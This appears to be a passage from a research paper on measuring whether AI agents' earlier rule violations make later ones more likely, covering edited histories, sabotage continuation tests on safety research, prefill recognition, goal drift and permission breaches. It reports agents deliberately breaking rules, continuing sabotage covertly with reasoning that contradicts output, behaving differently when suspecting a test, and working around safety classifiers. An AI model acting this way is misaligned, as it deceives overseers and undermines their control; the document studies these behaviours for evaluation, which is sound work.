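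Duplicate actions explain part of the harm. In 40 tasks, the original action had added a database entry. When that entry was present but the message reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second entry in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% when the message was accurate. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.5 were 19% and 11%. The agents did not rely on the message alone, since both models repeated the action much less often when the change was already in the database.

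The size of the conflict effect depends on the setting. In a similar experiment on the 319 AgentCE-Bench states, the difference was only 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.2. The AppWorld messages also differed in more than whether they were true, because only the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

These results matter for any test that deletes a violation from the history. Write Y(r, w) for the average outcome, where r is 1 if the record contains the step and w is 1 if the world contains its effect. The full effect of the step is

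Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0),

while a test that edits only the record measures

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1).

If we treat the AppWorld success message as r = 1 and the failure message as r = 0, the full effect is 49 − 45, or about 3.5 points before rounding. Editing only the record gives an effect of 10 points when the change is present and −17 points when it is absent. An evaluator who edited only the record could therefore get the size of the effect badly wrong, or even its sign.

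In the archive example, suppose the agent deletes a protected file at step 10, and the evaluator removes the command from the history but does not restore the file. The agent then finds the file missing with no record of why. It may search folders that it should not open or overwrite something while trying to recreate the file. The test would count these violations in the arm without the recorded violation, so it could miss true state dependence or suggest that a violation makes later ones less likely. The opposite mistake is to restore the file but leave the deletion command in the history, which gives the agent reason to treat the file as gone.

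The best comparison depends on what the operator can do. If the operator can roll back both the transcript and the files, it is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). If they can only edit the transcript, it is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), and if they can only restore files from a backup, it is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). Running all four combinations gives all three contrasts but takes twice as many runs as a two-arm test. An operator who restores a file can also add a truthful note about it, but the note needs its own control, because in a separate AppWorld test a neutral note alone raised Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate by 6.7 points.

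Violations that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a forbidden document, are the easiest to test because only the record differs between the arms. But the document's contents stay in the agent's context and may help or tempt it later. The neutral arm should therefore contain a permitted document of the same length with similar information, so that the main remaining difference is whether the agent was allowed to read it.

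## Testing whether models continue deliberate rule-breaking

Results on errors may not carry over to violations, because an agent can break a rule on purpose. A small model that repeats a failed tool call is mostly copying from its context, whereas many violations follow explicit deliberation. Claude judged 178 violations from the persistence condition of *Unfinished-Bench* and found that in 75% the agent had weighed the conflict between the rule and the task in writing. In 52, the agent took an exception route after the system blocked the normal one. In only 14 did the agent resend something after a rejection, the pattern closest to copying.

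When an agent deliberates before breaking a rule, its reasoning stays in the record of the run. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that had to plan a trip that reached Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and tried alternatives. Then it wrote that the strict policy would lead to failure, and began to treat the ban on flying as negotiable. The same argument would support a second violation. But an agent that notices it has broken a rule may also admit it, repair the damage and take more care.

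### When a violation makes the next one less likely

State dependence is negative if a violation lowers the hazard of later ones. Suppose every run has a hazard of 0.05 until its first violation and 0.01 afterwards. A 20-step run then averages 0.71 violations. Undoing each violation in both the record and the world, which helped in World B, would do harm here because it would keep the hazard at 0.05 and raise the average to 1.00, counting the undone violations as before.

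Differences between runs can hide the fact that a violation makes the next one less likely. Suppose that, in the two-type example, a violation at step 1 halves the hazard at step 2, from 0.30 to 0.15 in prone runs and from 0.01 to 0.005 in the others. Violations would still cluster in the log, with a step 2 violation rate of 11.7% after a violation and 3.1% after a clean step.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports an apparent negative effect. In two-turn conversations, most agents that complied with a rule in their first answer still complied 80–100% of the time after a neutral request to double-check. Non-compliant first answers often became compliant after the same request. The pattern reversed for GLM, whose compliance eroded while its violations persisted.

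Frequent correction is not enough to establish negative state dependence. If 10% of compliant answers turn non-compliant, a violation predicts fewer later violations than compliance does only if more than 90% of non-compliant answers turn compliant. Even then, the comparison would be between different conversations, which may differ in how inclined the agent was to comply. The same problem affects the study's finding that compliance lasted better when the agent had first maintained it against pressure from the user. Resisting may strengthen later compliance, but pressure also filters out the conversations in which the agent was only weakly inclined to comply.

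A test for a negative effect needs a setting where violations are fairly common, because a rate of zero cannot fall. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios. Each scenario described three harmful actions already taken and offered two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%.

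For the models with a rate of zero, the harmful history cannot have raised the rate by more than about four points in scenarios like these, but it could have lowered a rate that was already small. For the other models, we cannot tell how much of the 48% or 76% the history caused, because the neutral prompt was not tested with a safe history. Gemini's rate also fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options.

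The test with a second system prompt did include that control. Under this prompt, most models usually chose a harmful step after the harmful history, but none did so more than 8% of the time after an entirely safe one. A record of harmful acts can therefore have a very large effect, whose size depends on the accompanying instructions. The models made a single choice from hand-written summaries, with reasoning switched off where possible, so a working agent might behave differently.

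### The sabotage continuation tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) covers the most serious violations tested in this way. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company and worked through whole tasks without human intervention. The suite had 297 scenarios. In the unprompted tests, the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research, but none did. Graders flagged a few cases, but these turned out on manual review to be grading errors.

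For the continuation tests, AISI used a separate model to generate runs in which an agent had begun to sabotage the research. It cut these runs off at various points and let the tested model take over, to see whether that model would disclose and correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage. AISI repeated the tests in June for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Actively continued, April 2026 | Actively continued, June 2026 |
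|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% (preview version) | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | not reported | 1% |
| Mythos 5 | not reported | 14% |

The June tests used the release versions of the older models and new methods for making the environment realistic. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% in April to 2% in June, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between models in April. The right comparison for Mythos 5's 14% is therefore Mythos Preview's June rate.

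Mythos 5 did not sabotage research in the unprompted tests either. It was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research only when another model had already started the sabotage. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported the sevenfold difference without this condition. The tests found a difference in the hazard of a violation after a first one, but not in the hazard of the first violation.

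Some models also continued covertly. In April, when Mythos Preview continued sabotage from an inserted history that included reasoning about it, the model's reasoning disagreed with its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June, the figure for Mythos 5 was 69%. An evaluator who counted later violations from the output alone would miss many of them.

AISI did not test the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, before its release because Anthropic declined to provide access, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes a related measure, in which an investigating model inserts harmful turns in the tested model's voice and a judge scores how concerning the subsequent behaviour is. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5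 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic had reported a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The score covers only conversations with inserted harmful turns, so it can rank models but cannot show how much those turns changed their behaviour.

### Separating the act from the intent

The April result for Mythos Preview was 7% with the inserted histories against none with the ordinary ones. The inserted histories contained an act of sabotage and its consequences for the project, their reasoning and actions showed an intention to sabotage, and another model had written them. Any of these differences could account for the 7%, so the result does not isolate the effect of an earlier violation.

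The outcomes also differ, because a model can continue a sabotage attempt only if one is already under way, and in the unprompted tests none is. A fairer test would give every run a later opportunity to break a different rule, unrelated to the first plan, and count those violations.

Separating the act from the intent requires more arms. In the archive example, the tested agent could take over after any of these histories:

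| What the history contains | Stated intent to break the rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans to delete archived files and deletes one | Yes | Deliberate |
| The agent forms the same plan but has not yet acted | Yes | None |
| The agent misreads a folder name and deletes an archived file | No | Accidental |
| The agent lists a permitted folder | No | None |

Let Y(i, a) be the rate of later violations, where i is 1 if the history contains the intent and a is 1 if it contains the act. The effect of the act on an agent that already has the plan is

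Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0),

and the effect of an accidental violation is

Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

The AISI contrast is closest to Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which combines the effects of act and intent. If the plan alone led to violations in 7% of continuations, the completed act would add nothing, and blocking it would prevent the harm from that act but no later violations. If the plan alone led to violations in 2%, the act would add five percentage points.

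The two deletion histories leave the archive in the same state, so comparing them shows whether the agent's reason for deleting the file matters. A model might keep breaking rules after a deliberate violation because it treats the plan as its own, yet apologise and take more care after an accident. State dependence would then be positive for deliberate violations and negative for accidental ones, and an average over both could be close to zero.

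An evaluator would need about 270 continuations per arm for an 80% chance of distinguishing 7% from 2% at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 7% from 5% would take about 2,200 per arm.

### Histories the model did not write

A prefill is text placed in a model's history as if the model had written it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, let models continue prefilled histories of serious misconduct and then asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them.

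The researchers could not measure a false-positive rate for this test because they had no comparable misconduct that the model had written itself. The rate matters because a model may disown almost anything. On ordinary programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the runs it saw, including most of its own successful ones. The researchers could measure false positives on harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. On these questions, Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of inserted texts that contradicted its usual preference and never disowned an unaltered text.

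Recognition seems to vary a good deal between models and settings. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the full paper on AISI's April tests, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report low recognition in all four models they tested. Opus 4.5 was not among them, so the two results do not conflict. Some apparent recognition comes from accidental clues. In one set of programming runs, the evaluation software left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

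If a model recognises that a history was inserted, this could bias the estimated effect of a violation downwards. Suppose a model recognises half of the inserted histories and never continues the violation in those. An observed continuation rate of 7% would then mean a rate of 14% among the histories it took for its own. The bias could also go upwards, because a model that concludes from an inserted history that the whole situation is a test might continue the violation, expecting no real harm.

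Evaluators cannot correct for this by asking the model which histories it recognised. In the preference experiments, the correlation between a model's accuracy at recognising inserted text and its tendency to depart from that text was only 0.08. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of cases, and recognised the insertion but went along with it in 4%. Writing style mainly affected recognition, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it departed from the text. Imitating a model's style may therefore make a history harder to recognise without making the model more likely to continue it.

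Researchers also cannot rely on the model to object to tampering. Models that were only told to continue a tampered conversation almost never mentioned the replaced messages, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Kirk and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 Preview mentioned the possibility of being tested notably often without prompting. Its 0% continuation rate could reflect a real disposition to correct sabotage, or how it behaves when it suspects it is being observed.

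### Goal drift under inherited histories

A milder form of rule-breaking is goal drift, in which an agent departs from the objective in its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a simulated stock market where agents had to maximise profit while under pressure from messages to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models barely did.

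After GPT-4o-mini had drifted, the newer models then took over and continued for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to identify the right goal when they reasoned, but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

As in the AISI tests, the agent inherited a history it had not produced, and the effects of that history were still present in its environment. The drift score is based on everything the agent holds, including what it inherited. If all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose an agent inherits 100 units in the wrong stocks and puts 10 new units into the right ones at each of ten steps. Every new purchase is correct, yet the score falls only from 1 to 0.5. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most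 of the models that kept drifting invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks.

Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. But GPT-5-mini recovered fully when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held, and struggled to recover when the prompt left this out. Part of the inherited drift may therefore come from misreading the rule, which would have the same effect whatever the previous agent had done.

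The main takeover experiment also used a single drifting run, repeated with ten random seeds, so it provides little evidence about other histories. A useful control would be a GPT-4o-mini run that had not drifted. When Menon and colleagues tried a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room, with five seeds, most models recovered from the inherited drift.

One of their experiments used each model's own history. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. The earlier steps were correct when the agent took them, so this resembles the effect of correct precedents that Tian and colleagues found. The experiment shows that a model's own past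 actions can lead it to continue a course of action that has become wrong, but it doesn't show that a past violation would lead to more violations.

### Using a model's own violations

An evaluator could avoid the problem of authorship by using violations that a model commits unprompted. The evaluator would branch a run at such a violation, keeping the original step in one arm and sampling clean steps in the other, so that both arms contain only the model's own words and actions. The histories would also appear about as often as the model produces them, which is the right weighting for an operator who plans to undo violations.

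Deliberate violations are hard to find in sufficient numbers. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. To collect 250 such violations, an evaluator would have to search more than 2.5 million completions. The unprompted tests for research sabotage produced no cases.

Milder violations are much easier to obtain. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and must get consent or authority before certain steps. Among runs that achieved all the required outcomes, the first breach of permission came a median of 42% of the way through, leaving plenty of the run to check for a second.

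But the breaches depended heavily on the task. Of the 256 combinations of model and task with any breach, 68% had one in at least two runs. In seven hard tasks, no run achieved the outcomes without breaking a rule, and the breaches almost always involved one particular permission. Branching runs in such tasks may leave no clean siblings, and if a task has only one permission that agents tend to miss, they may also have no realistic opportunity for a second violation. An evaluator would have to choose tasks where the agent sometimes complies, and add later decisions that depend on other permissions.
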